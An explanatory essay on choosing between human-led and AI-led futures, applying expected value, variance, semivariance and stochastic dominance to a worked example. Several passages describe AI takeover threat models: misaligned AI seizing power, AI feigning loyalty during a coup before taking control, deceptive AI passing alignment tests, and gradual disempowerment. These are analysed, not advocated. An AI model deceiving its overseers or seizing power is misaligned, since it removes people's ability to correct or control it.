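# Risk, predictability and the choice between human-led and AI-led futures

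## The choice between a human-led and an AI-led future

Whether people or AI systems should steer civilisation over the long run is a question in ethics and AI governance. AI systems already do work that calls for judgement, and some researchers expect them to become better than people at making the most consequential decisions. Some writers want people to keep making those decisions, while others would transfer them to AI systems once certain conditions hold. Predictability is relevant because one kind of future may be harder to foresee than the other, with more room for both very good and very bad results. That difference would not settle how to choose between them, since a wide range of possible results might be a defect in itself, or might matter only because it tends to come with other things that people have reason to avoid.

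### Who does the steering

This section uses "steward" to mean whoever makes the decisions that most shape the long-run future. The steward can be people, AI systems or a mix of the two, and stewardship comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a government that loses control of one industry may still direct the country. Enough disruption can also cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it. A future could therefore have no effective steward, which would make it neither human-led nor AI-led.

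In a human-led future, people keep the final say. In the familiar version, many people share it through elections, courts and markets, though AI systems may still do most of the work. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The plan's goal is still to keep people in control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

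An arrangement like that is hard to classify because the people at the top may no longer decide anything. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, suggests a test based on a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. Kokotajlo also separates handing over decisions, where AI systems in practice make them, from handing over trust, where AI systems could do people grave harm and people rely on them not to. Both are matters of degree. One reader of the draft objected that a company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed trust to them. The objection is weaker against the vizier test, because that test concerns who makes the decisions, and whoever makes them is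 the steward.

A future still counts as human-led if a small group of people seizes decisive power, so the term does not imply approval. Takeover means the seizure of decisive power without consent, whether by AI systems or by a small group of people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on takeovers by people, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to attempt one. Its central argument is that advanced AI removes an old check on power, since even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. A ruler with an AI workforce loyal to one person would not need them, and could use the same systems to stay in power indefinitely. Human control may also not last, because AI systems that only pretended to be loyal during the coup may later take power for themselves.

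An AI-led future is one in which AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. It could begin with a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from the ones their makers tried to give them. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson warns against assuming that the AI in charge would be typical, because selection effects make any person or AI that seizes the world likely to be less moral than the average of its kind.

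A handoff is a deliberate or accepted transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends a handoff under certain conditions. There should first be strong evidence that the systems are not hiding motives of their own. Before they take over most decisions, they should be far more intelligent than people, good at moral philosophy, and stable in their preferences but still willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should also have proved themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company, and then spent time advising on large ones. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a future that is only partly AI-led, in which people keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the cosmos.

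AI systems can also gain control over decisions without anyone seizing it or choosing to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI labour becomes more competitive with human labour, both reasons weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. People might stay rich and lose only their influence, or they might become unable to afford land and energy.

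*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the idea of permanent disempowerment only to cases where people have lost for good the practical means of challenging decisions and revising the arrangements that govern AI. Ordinary delegation does not meet that standard. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a good handoff could look much like gradual disempowerment from the outside, but says the two differ mainly in the kind of AI that ends up in charge, with morally scrupulous systems in a good handoff and short-sighted profit-maximisers in gradual disempowerment.

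### The size of the stakes

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years for which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion. Settling even a small part of the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars, would make the number much larger, as would digital minds, which run on computers. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, but advises against taking the number too literally. The size of the future matters more if later generations can't start afresh. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown about a windy green, which stays put once it drops into a hole. AI could fix the world's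 course in this way. Anyone can copy code, so an AI system can outlast any piece of hardware, and its influence could last as long. An event that fixes some feature of the future with high probability is usually called lock-in.

### Putting numbers on futures

Choosing between a human-led and an AI-led future is more like choosing between lottery tickets than choosing between outcomes. The standard way to describe a ticket is with a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The ticket's expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The ticket pays either £300 or nothing on any one draw, but it would pay £3 on average over a great many draws.

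Applying the same arithmetic to futures requires a scale of value. Here, 0 is a future empty of anything that matters, and 100 is the best feasible future. Negative numbers are futures worse than empty, such as one where enormous numbers of digital minds suffer. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses nearly the same scale, from 0 to 1. Its 0 is human extinction with no morally valuable successor, and its 1 is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so "best feasible" is a demanding but possible standard. Where a future falls on the scale depends on which theory of value is used. The total view, for example, adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives.

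Whether to rank futures by expected value also depends on what the numbers measure. In one essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define amounts of value using gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one exactly when it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone might think it would be dreadful to toss a coin for civilisation, and judge a modest but pleasant future to be better than the toss. This definition doesn't count that person as risk-averse. It gives the modest future more than half the value of the best feasible one. The numbers already include the dislike of gambling, so ranking by expected value follows from how the scale is defined.

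Building a scale from how someone ranks gambles is legitimate, but it settles the question about predictability in advance. To keep that question open, the numbers have to measure how much good each future contains, judged as if that future were certain to happen. It is disputed whether such amounts exist independently of how anyone ranks gambles.

Values of this kind don't determine how to rank the lotteries. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* describes the common approach, expected moral value theory, which says that the morally best option is the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of value. A person who ranks options by expected value alone is risk-neutral. Many people are not risk-neutral about smaller things. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a choice between two bird reserves, one offering ten new species for certain and the other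 a 60% chance of twenty and a 40% chance of none. The gamble is better on average, at twelve species to ten, but many people would still take the certain ten, and the essay doesn't treat that as unreasonable.

### An example with two futures

The choice between a human-led and an AI-led future has the same structure as the choice of reserve, but it has more possible outcomes, and neither option guarantees a particular one. A hypothetical example makes this concrete.

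| Option | Possible values and their probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led future H | 50% chance of 20; 50% chance of 40 | 30 |
| AI-led future A | 10% chance of −40; 50% chance of 10; 40% chance of 90 | 37 |

The expected value of H is 10 + 20 = 30, and that of A is −4 + 5 + 36 = 37. A's value of −40 might represent a handoff to systems that turn out to be misaligned and cruel, its 10 a huge civilisation that spends most of its resources on things of little worth, and its 90 a handoff that goes the way its advocates hope. H's two values might represent a future in which a few people hold power and one in which many do. An option's spread, meaning how far apart its possible values lie, therefore includes uncertainty about which kind of human-led or AI-led future will arrive.

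These figures are illustrative and not based on any measurement. They may well be too high. H averages 30 out of 100, whereas MacAskill thinks we should expect a future in which humanity survives to reach less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible one. The example also assumes that A has both the higher average and the wider spread, which needs testing against what is known about people and AI systems. This assumption is useful because it creates a trade-off between average and spread. If H had both the higher average and the narrower spread, hardly anyone would need to decide how much spread matters.

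As things stand, an AI-led future has a 60% chance of turning out worse than all the possible outcomes of a human-led future and a 40% chance of turning out better than all of them. Does the wider spread of the AI-led future count against it? If so, how much, and why?

"How much" has a fairly exact meaning in the example. A's average is 7 points higher than H's, so anyone who accepts the table and still picks H must think that something about A's distribution outweighs those 7 points.

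Not everyone who picks H accepts the table. Suppose a person thinks the bad outcome has a 20% chance and the good one only 30%. A's expected value falls to 24, so H has the higher average. That person may talk about danger and caution, but is ranking futures as a risk-neutral person would, with more pessimistic probabilities. Another person accepts every figure in the table and prefers H because it is less uncertain. The two agree on what to do but would respond differently to better evidence. News that AI systems were safer than the first person feared could change that person's mind, while the second might want a margin of more than 7 points before accepting a wider range of outcomes.

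Davidson expects the values of AI systems to be better on average than a random person's, by human standards, but also far more uncertain.

Making the averages equal can separate the two motives. If A's best outcome falls from 90 to 72.5 and everything else stays the same, both options have an expected value of 30. Someone who cares only about the average will then be indifferent, so anyone who still prefers H is responding to something else in the distribution.

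That something else need not be the spread itself, so it matters why someone prefers H. Replacing A's −40 with 0 in the original table helps separate the possible reasons. Someone who would now switch to A was objecting to the chance of a future worse than nothing, not to uncertainty between 10 and 90. Someone who still prefers H may want the assurance of at least 20. And someone who says that nobody could know the chance of disaster to be 10%, rather than 2% or 40%, is objecting to the probabilities, so changing the outcomes won't answer the objection.

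## Variance, downside risk and predictability

We need a measure of spread to tell whether someone prefers H because of spread itself. The usual measure is variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, weighted by probability. H's outcomes both lie 10 points from its expected value of 30, so its variance is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. A has an expected value of 37, and its outcomes lie 77 points below, 27 points below and 53 points above that value, so its variance is 0.1 × 5,929 + 0.5 × 729 + 0.4 × 2,809 = 2,081.

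Variance is measured in squared points, which are hard to picture. Its square root, the standard deviation, is measured in points and is 10 for H and about 46 for A. Squaring also gives much more weight to outcomes far from the mean. A's outcome of −40 is only a fifth as likely as its outcome of 10, yet it adds more to the variance (593 against 365).

### Spread that every risk-averse person dislikes

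When two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person prefers the one with less spread, but variance is only one way of deciding which that is. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared variance with three other tests of whether one option is riskier than another with the same average. Under the first test, the riskier option amounts to the other plus random noise. Under the second, every risk-averse person, meaning someone for whom each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before, would prefer the other option. Under the third, a mean-preserving spread turns the other option into the riskier one by moving probability from the middle towards both extremes without changing the average. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that these three tests always rank options the same way, and that variance sometimes ranks them differently.

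H and A have different averages, so the tests don't yet apply. Subtracting 7 from each of A's outcomes gives −47, 3 and 83, with an average of 30 and the same variance as before. This lowered version of A is H with noise added. The noise replaces each of H's outcomes with a gamble that has the same average. An outcome of 20 becomes a 10% chance of −47, a 62.5% chance of 3 and a 27.5% chance of 83. An outcome of 40 becomes a gamble on the same three outcomes with chances of 10%, 37.5% and 52.5%. H's two outcomes are equally likely, so the overall chances are 10%, 50% and 40%, the same as for the lowered A. Because the noise adds nothing on average, every risk-averse chooser would prefer H to the lowered A, as would people who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

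Seven points is the smallest reduction that produces this agreement. After any smaller one, A still has the higher average, and a person who is only slightly risk-averse will still choose it. With the original table, risk-averse people can disagree. Suppose two of them give extra weight to points below 20. A's expected shortfall below 20 is 0.1 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 points, and H has none. The person who counts those points one and a half times takes 5.5 off A's average, leaving 31.5, and picks A over H's 30. The person who counts them double takes off 11, leaving 26, and picks H.

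Stochastic dominance extends this kind of comparison to options with different averages. In *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) explain that one option has first-order dominance over another if, for every target, it is no more likely to end at or below that target, and for at least one target it is less likely. Everyone who prefers more value to less should then choose it. Second-order dominance compares expected shortfalls, meaning the chance of missing a target multiplied by the average size of the miss. If one option's expected shortfall is never larger than the other's, and is smaller for at least one target, every risk-averse person who prefers more value to less should choose it.

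Neither future dominates the other in the original table. H has the smaller expected shortfall at a target of 20, but at a target of 90 its shortfall is 60 and A's is 53. The shortfalls are equal at a target of 72.5, so a person who minds missing out on an excellent future has a reason to take A. Lowering A by 7 removes that advantage, and H then does at least as well at every target. When averages are equal, second-order dominance and mean-preserving spreads are equivalent criteria. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, proves part of this equivalence by constructing the sequence of spreads that leads from the better option to the worse one.

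These tests leave many pairs of options with equal averages unranked. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that, in each such pair, some risk-averse people will prefer the first option and others the second. Variance ranks every such pair, but each ranking contradicts some of those people's preferences.

### Why low variance cannot be the goal

Engineers have good reasons to dislike variance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of flight software and reactor protection systems, which must respond the same way every time. But a reactor protection system that consistently did nothing would be useless. The demand for consistency makes sense in these systems because their designers also require the response to be correct.

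Without that second demand, minimising variance would mean choosing terrible futures. A guaranteed −40 and certain extinction both have zero variance, so both would rank above H.

Incompetence can lower variance too. Suppose a steward will either achieve a future worth V, with probability p, or achieve nothing. The variance is p(1 − p)V², which is largest when p is one half and falls towards zero as success becomes either certain or impossible. If V is 100, a steward with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 2,500, and one with a 1% chance has a variance of 99. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently an AI agent performs a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts, so an agent that always fails gets the highest score, 1. That's reasonable for a score that researchers read alongside accuracy, but using it alone would be a bad way to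 choose an agent.

A more sensible rule starts from expected value and subtracts a penalty for variance. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit of variance, a guaranteed future worth 10 scores 10. A future with a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth 100 has an expected value of 19 and a variance of 729, so it scores 19 − 14.58 = 4.42. The rule ranks the guaranteed future higher, even though the alternative is never worse and might be far better.

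The same flaw is familiar in finance, where choosing investments by their mean and variance is standard practice. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from Maccheroni and colleagues with four equally likely states of the world. One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 across these states, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. An investor who subtracts the variance from the mean picks the first, even though the second never pays less.

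Changing the trade-off between mean and variance doesn't remove the problem in general. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, revisit an argument that the insurance theorist Karl Borch published in 1969. A penalty of 0.025 would make someone indifferent between any option with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225 and any option with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. One lottery ticket that pays 25 or −5 on a coin toss, and another that pays 45 or −5 on the same toss, have those means and variances, but nobody should be indifferent between them. Borch gave formulas for building such tickets and concluded that mean and variance can't represent a rational person's preferences at all. Johnstone and Lindley think that goes too far, because a person may be indifferent between some options with those means and variances, but can't sensibly be indifferent between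 all of them.

A result in Wang and colleagues' paper implies that, with a penalty of 0.02, improving any outcome that is already more than 25 points above the average lowers an option's score. A's outcome of 90 is 53 points above its average, so raising that outcome to 91 would lower A's score from about −4.6 to about −5.1.

A small enough penalty avoids this if values have limits. If every possible future lay between −100 and 100, a penalty of 0.0025 or less would never favour a dominated option. But it would be too weak to change the choice in the example, since A would score about 31.8 and H about 29.8.

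Some defenders of mean and variance limit the method to options whose distributions have the same shape and differ only in centre and width, as bell curves do. The method works for those options, but H and A have different shapes. Maccheroni and colleagues change the rule instead, ignoring any part of a payoff above a cap. In the example with four states the cap is 2.5, which leaves the investor indifferent between the two investments, although one is plainly better. Wang and colleagues give every improvement at least some weight, so the better investment ranks higher. Both changes stop good outcomes from counting against an option, and what remains looks more like concern about bad outcomes than a dislike of spread.

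### Measuring the bad outcomes

Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026) point out in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* that variance treats good and bad surprises alike, whereas investors usually worry more about the bad ones. More than half of A's variance comes from its outcome of 90, the kind of outcome semivariance leaves out. Semivariance averages the squared distances below a reference point, which can be the option's own average or a fixed target, and counts any outcome above that point as a distance of zero.

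The table compares H and A on several measures. It also includes a version of A in which the best outcome rises from 90 to 100, which nobody could consider a change for the worse.

| Measure | H | A | A with a best outcome of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 30 | 37 | 41 |
| Variance | 100 | 2,081 | 2,529 |
| Semivariance below the average | 50 | 957 | 1,137 |
| Semivariance below 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
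| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Skewness | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Improving the best outcome raises the variance. It also raises the semivariance below the average, because the average rises and leaves the two poorer outcomes further below it. But Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that subtracting the square root of this semivariance from the expected value never favours an option over one that dominates it at second order, provided the weight on the subtraction is no more than 1. In the example, any weight above about 0.29 favours H. A person can therefore prefer H on grounds of downside risk without adopting a rule that penalises improvements.

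A fixed target avoids the moving reference point, but choosing one means making a judgement about what matters. With a target of 0, only futures worse than an empty one count as bad, while a target of 20 also includes a huge civilisation that wastes most of what it has.

Finance uses the term tail value at risk for the average of the worst outcomes, and anyone using the measure must choose how much of the distribution to include. The worst half of A averages 0 and the worst tenth averages −40. For H, both averages are 20. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) lists this measure as consistent with second-order dominance and standard deviation as inconsistent with it. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent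 average.

Skewness describes which side of a distribution has the longer tail, and it can distinguish options with the same variance. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) use choices between sets of four equally likely payments. One set is 30, 70, 100 and 100, and the other is 50, 50, 80 and 120. Both have a mean of 75 and a variance of 825, but the first has its long tail on the low side. Economists call people prudent if they prefer the long tail on the high side. The 658 children and adolescents in the experiment were prudent on the whole, as adults are in earlier studies. This is evidence about people's preferences over small sums of money, and it doesn't establish how anyone should choose for a civilisation.

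A small change to the payments shows how a risk-averse person can sensibly choose the option with more variance. If the 80 and 120 in the second set become 75 and 125, its mean is still 75, but its variance is now 938, compared with 825 for the first set. Anyone who is risk-neutral except for giving extra weight to amounts below 50 will prefer the second set, because it never pays less than 50.

Skewness may not reveal downside risk either. A's skewness is close to zero, almost the same as H's, because the small chance of −40 and the larger chance of 90 nearly cancel out in the calculation. Adding more summary statistics doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, a risk-averse investor with any common utility function may sometimes prefer a project with a lower mean, higher variance and less positive skewness than its rival. The only safe way to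 compare options is to look at their outcomes and the probability of each.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

So far, "unpredictable" has meant that an option's possible values are far apart. People also use the word when they don't know the probabilities, when a steward behaves inconsistently, and when they fear a result that nobody could undo. These problems can occur separately and call for different responses.

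The spread of a bet's outcomes is separate from uncertainty about its odds, which is called ambiguity. A bet on a fair coin can have an enormous spread even though everyone knows the odds, while a bet that pays either 29 or 31 has a tiny spread even if nobody knows which is more likely. Someone who can't say whether A's chance of disaster is 2% or 40% is troubled by ambiguity.

An inconsistent steward behaves differently from one occasion to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the errors of AI systems into bias, a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which here means giving different answers on different tries. Errors from bias resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal, while errors from variance resemble industrial accidents. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal would be highly predictable to anyone who had watched it for a while.

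Consistency can widen the range of possible outcomes for a whole future. Suppose a steward makes 100 decisions, each worth one point if it goes well. An erratic steward gets each decision right half the time, independently of the others, so the total averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A consistent steward is equally likely to get every decision right or every decision wrong. The total still averages 50, but the standard deviation is 50 because good decisions never offset bad ones.

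That calculation assumes that a bad decision loses only one point. If a single mistake could ruin everything, a steward who gets each decision right 99% of the time would get all 100 right only about 37% of the time. Consistency also has practical advantages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures people can foresee are better than rarer ones that come without warning, presumably because people can prepare for what they expect.

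An outcome is irreversible if people cannot correct it later, whether or not it was predictable. The table for H and A gives the values of whole futures, so a permanent disaster already has a lower value than one that later generations put right. Subtracting more for permanence would count the same harm twice. Irreversibility does give a separate reason to delay a choice that might lock in an outcome, if waiting would bring better information.

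### Whose uncertainty it is

An option's spread depends on what the person judging it knows. Suppose a perfectly reliable test could reveal whether A's systems are the cruel kind that would produce −40. The test changes what the person knows without changing the systems. Before the test, A's standard deviation is about 46. A clean result rules out −40, which raises the expected value to about 46 and lowers the standard deviation to about 40. A bad result leaves −40 as the only possible outcome, so the standard deviation falls to zero. Someone who received the bad result could predict the outcome exactly and would have every reason to avoid it.

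Two people with different evidence can assign different spreads of outcomes to the same future without either making a mistake. A narrow spread can also reflect overconfidence. Someone who has never considered how a human-led future might go badly will find it more predictable than someone who has, but that doesn't make it any safer. A fair comparison between the human-led and AI-led futures has to use the same evidence for both.

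Predictability also depends on whether a person is trying to predict an agent's actions or their result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an encyclopedia entry about reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well by making those moves. Yet the stronger a chess program is, the more confident people can be that it will win. A companion entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, gives that name to this combination of less confidence about the actions and more about the result.

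An AI steward's individual decisions might therefore surprise everyone without making the value of the future any harder to predict. But Deep Blue's programmers could be confident about the result because they knew it would try to win. If people don't know what an AI steward is trying to achieve, greater skill makes them more confident that it will succeed but doesn't help them predict how good the future will be.

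## How widely human-led and AI-led futures might differ in value

The value of an AI-led future depends heavily on what the AI systems in charge care about. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives reasons to expect their values to be better on average than a random person's. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors survive and have children. These traits can still benefit people within their own lifetimes, because nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all day. Developers can monitor an AI system much more closely during training and reward it for kindness and honesty far more often than anyone rewards a child.

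That argument extrapolates from models that are trained heavily to be helpful, harmless and honest. Davidson thinks future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as games and software projects, with rewards that depend only on getting the job done. This could teach them to make progress every minute and to avoid anything the task doesn't require. Systems with those drives might spend much of the future on things people would see no value in. Davidson still expects them to create a lot of value, because some of the training in kindness would remain, but the higher average is less secure than it looks from current models.

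The uncertainty about AI values also differs in kind from the variation among people. The range of people's values is fairly well known, but nobody knows what values training will give an AI system, and every copy of that system will share them. Dividing power among many stewards therefore reduces the uncertainty more when the stewards are people than when they are copies of one AI system. If each member of a group has values with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two members is r, the average of n members has a standard deviation of σ√(r + (1 − r)/n). For a thousand people with σ = 1 and r = 0, that is about 0.03. For a thousand exact copies of an AI system with σ = 2, r is 1 and the standard deviation stays at 2. If the AI systems differed enough that r was 0.5, it would be about 1.4.

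In the comments that Forethought published under Bentham's Bulldog's essay, one reader similarly suggested that a democracy of AI systems could have less variable results than an AI dictatorship if the systems weren't all clones. But it is too optimistic to assume that people's mistakes have zero correlation. If nearly everyone neglects the same group of beings, adding more voters won't correct the mistake.

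### Stewards who seize power

The people or AI systems that seize power are not a random sample of their groups. Davidson uses a graph to show how this could reverse the ranking of people and AI systems, and a made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the moral quality of values follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. Suppose also that only agents that score below −1 seize power, which leaves about 16% of people and 23% of AI systems.

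The mean of the part of a bell curve below a cutoff c is μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where μ is the mean of the whole curve, σ is its standard deviation, and z is (c − μ)/σ. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of that curve below z. For people, z is −1 and the result is −0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AI systems, z is −0.75 and the result is 0.5 − 2 × 0.301/0.227, or about −2.2. In this example, AI systems are better than people on average, but AI systems that seize power are worse on average than people who do.

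The difference in spread accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two groups of power-seizers. If the standard deviation for AI systems were only 1.13, the two groups would already be about equally bad. With a standard deviation of 2, the average AI system would have to score about 5.6 before the AI systems that seized power were as good as the people who did. At that average, only about one AI system in 2,000 would fall below the cutoff. Comparing how bad the takeovers would be leaves out how likely each one is, which anyone deciding whether to build or trust these systems also needs to know.

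Davidson doesn't think the cutoff belongs on this scale, because whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects the law and other people's freedom, and less on what it would do with the world afterwards. An agent with excellent goals but no such scruples would still have a reason to take over. So an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had given it bad goals.

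The example can include this objection if each agent has separate scores for cooperativeness and goals. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of ρ, and the least cooperative 16% of people and 23% of AI systems seize power. Among those who seize power, the average goal score is then about −1.53ρ for people and 0.5 − 2.66ρ for AI systems. When ρ is 1, the results are the same as before. When ρ is 0.3, people average −0.46 and AI systems −0.30, so the AI systems are better again. They are better whenever ρ is below about 0.44.

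The correlation may well be higher for people. Davidson expects people who would seize the world for themselves to be unusually likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Some would be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI system with alien goals would have no such motive for hurting anyone. Davidson allows that a ruler with secure power and abundant technology might behave better, since rulers often behave badly to protect their position. A human ruler would also be more likely than a highly capable AI to blunder when dealing with threats or dangerous technology, unless the ruler followed AI advice. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

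Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned several steps in the Forethought essay. Davidson expects AI systems to care about things that people can recognise, because both learn many of the same concepts. One reader replied that neural networks often learn goals their trainers didn't intend, such as looking for rulers in medical images instead of tumours. People can easily recognise a ruler, so the example shows that training can miss its target, but not that the result will be alien. The reader expected goals to become harder to recognise as systems grow more complex, but knew of no strong evidence for this.

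The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely to end in human extinction, since hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. Another replied that no conqueror has ever been able to replace the whole population with machines, so history offers little evidence of what one would do with that power. But even a terrible regime might end one day if people survive it. A third reader thought Davidson's own arguments suggested, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

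Takeovers by AI systems that developers almost aligned may also be more relevant than the average takeover to deciding whether to work on AI safety. Extra work makes a difference where developers only just succeed or only just fail, and AI systems that were almost aligned are more likely to have kept some human values.

### Stewards whom people choose

A wide spread of scores helps people who can choose agents from the top of it. Suppose people can measure the scores perfectly and hand power only to agents that score above 1. The same two bell curves then give the opposite result from the one they give in a takeover.

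| How the steward gets power | Average for people | Average for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.5 |
| By seizing it, with a score below −1 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| By being chosen, with a score above 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The last row depends on the test. If the test measured nothing, the average for the chosen AI systems would drop back to 0.5, and if skilful deceivers passed most easily, the average could fall below 0.5.

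Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, believes that a handoff to the right AI systems would reduce the chance of a moral catastrophe and increase the chance of a near-best future. If he's right, there may be no trade-off between average and spread, because the AI-led future would be better at both ends. In the example of H and A, by contrast, A has both the best outcome and the worst.

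The argument about catastrophe starts with the fact that most past societies did terrible things that their members accepted, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people for their religion. It would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid serious mistakes. Most future minds may be digital, and people who pay almost no attention to the suffering of wild animals might ignore the suffering of digital minds too. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think AI advisers would solve this. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, so people could also accept what an adviser told them about digital minds and do nothing.

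The argument about near-best futures involves three kinds of world. In an optimal world, decision-makers use resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody directs most resources towards any moral aim, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a successful handoff would lead to an optimal world if there are objective moral truths and a compromise world if there aren't, while a future without a handoff would be unguided. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

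These ratios would justify taking large risks. Suppose the optimal world is worth 100, the compromise 10 and the unguided world 1. If there are no objective moral truths, a successful handoff is worth 10. If a failed handoff is worth 0, a handoff has the higher expected value as long as its chance of failure is below 90%. If failure is worth −40, like A's worst outcome, the limit drops to 18%. If failure is worth −40 but there are objective moral truths and success is worth 100, the limit is about 71%. The limit therefore depends heavily on how bad a failure would be, which the three kinds of world don't cover. Bentham's Bulldog deals with failure separately, by opposing a handoff until there is strong evidence that the systems are aligned.

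Several of the readers' comments at Forethought concern whether anyone could get that evidence. Philosophers disagree about the hardest moral questions, so there are no agreed answers to check an AI system's moral judgement against. Another reader saw a conflict between alignment and moral discovery. If the moral truth differs greatly from what people value, a system aligned with people might refuse to act on it, and a system that did act on it might look misaligned. The compromise world also has a practical problem, because nobody has detailed data on what billions of people value, though one reader thought a census of values could fix that.

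The most serious objection in the comments is that a company or government able to rewrite an AI system could make it virtuous, wait for people to hand over power, and then change its values. Since the AI systems would run every institution, whoever captured the systems would control all the institutions at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that systems controlled by a corporation or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and the proposal covers only virtuous ones. That's true, but it leaves open how to stop someone from rewriting a system that was virtuous when it took over. Capture would also widen the spread of outcomes, because all the institutions would go wrong at the same time.

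### Whether human values deserve special weight

Adelstein's case is about AI systems with carefully chosen values. Unaligned systems, which don't share human preferences, are harder to judge. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, discussed them in a 2024 exchange with Matthew Barnett, who doubts that human values deserve special weight.

Barnett's argument assumes total utilitarianism, so a satisfied AI is worth as much as an equally satisfied person. Unaligned systems might well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and people. They would also learn human ideas about what matters from their training data. People don't set a high standard by utilitarian measures, since few want to create as many happy beings as possible, and many would rather preserve wild habitats than improve the lives of the animals in them. Barnett concludes that the value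 of a future run by unaligned AI is very uncertain and could plausibly be about the same as that of a human-run one. This uncertainty is no reason to expect a low value, just as not having seen how a die landed is no reason to expect a low number.

Greenblatt replied that most of the value in the future will probably come from agents who deliberately try to create it, so it matters who those agents are and what they make. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people, after long reflection, to agree more with one another than with AI systems, whose training might give them strange and very specific goals. Two agents who both try to create good experiences may still disagree so much about which ones are good that each would see the other's work as a hundred times less valuable than its own.

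Altruistic people wouldn't need to be a majority to control most of the computing power. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people, weighted by their resources, want to use enormous amounts of it for altruistic projects, while the other 90% compete for status by buying things like land on Earth. The 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. This is a good reason not to judge a human-led future by the average person's priorities. But the argument works only if the two groups can trade, and a group of AI systems might also contain an altruistic minority. Greenblatt admits that the argument doesn't make a positive case for human control.

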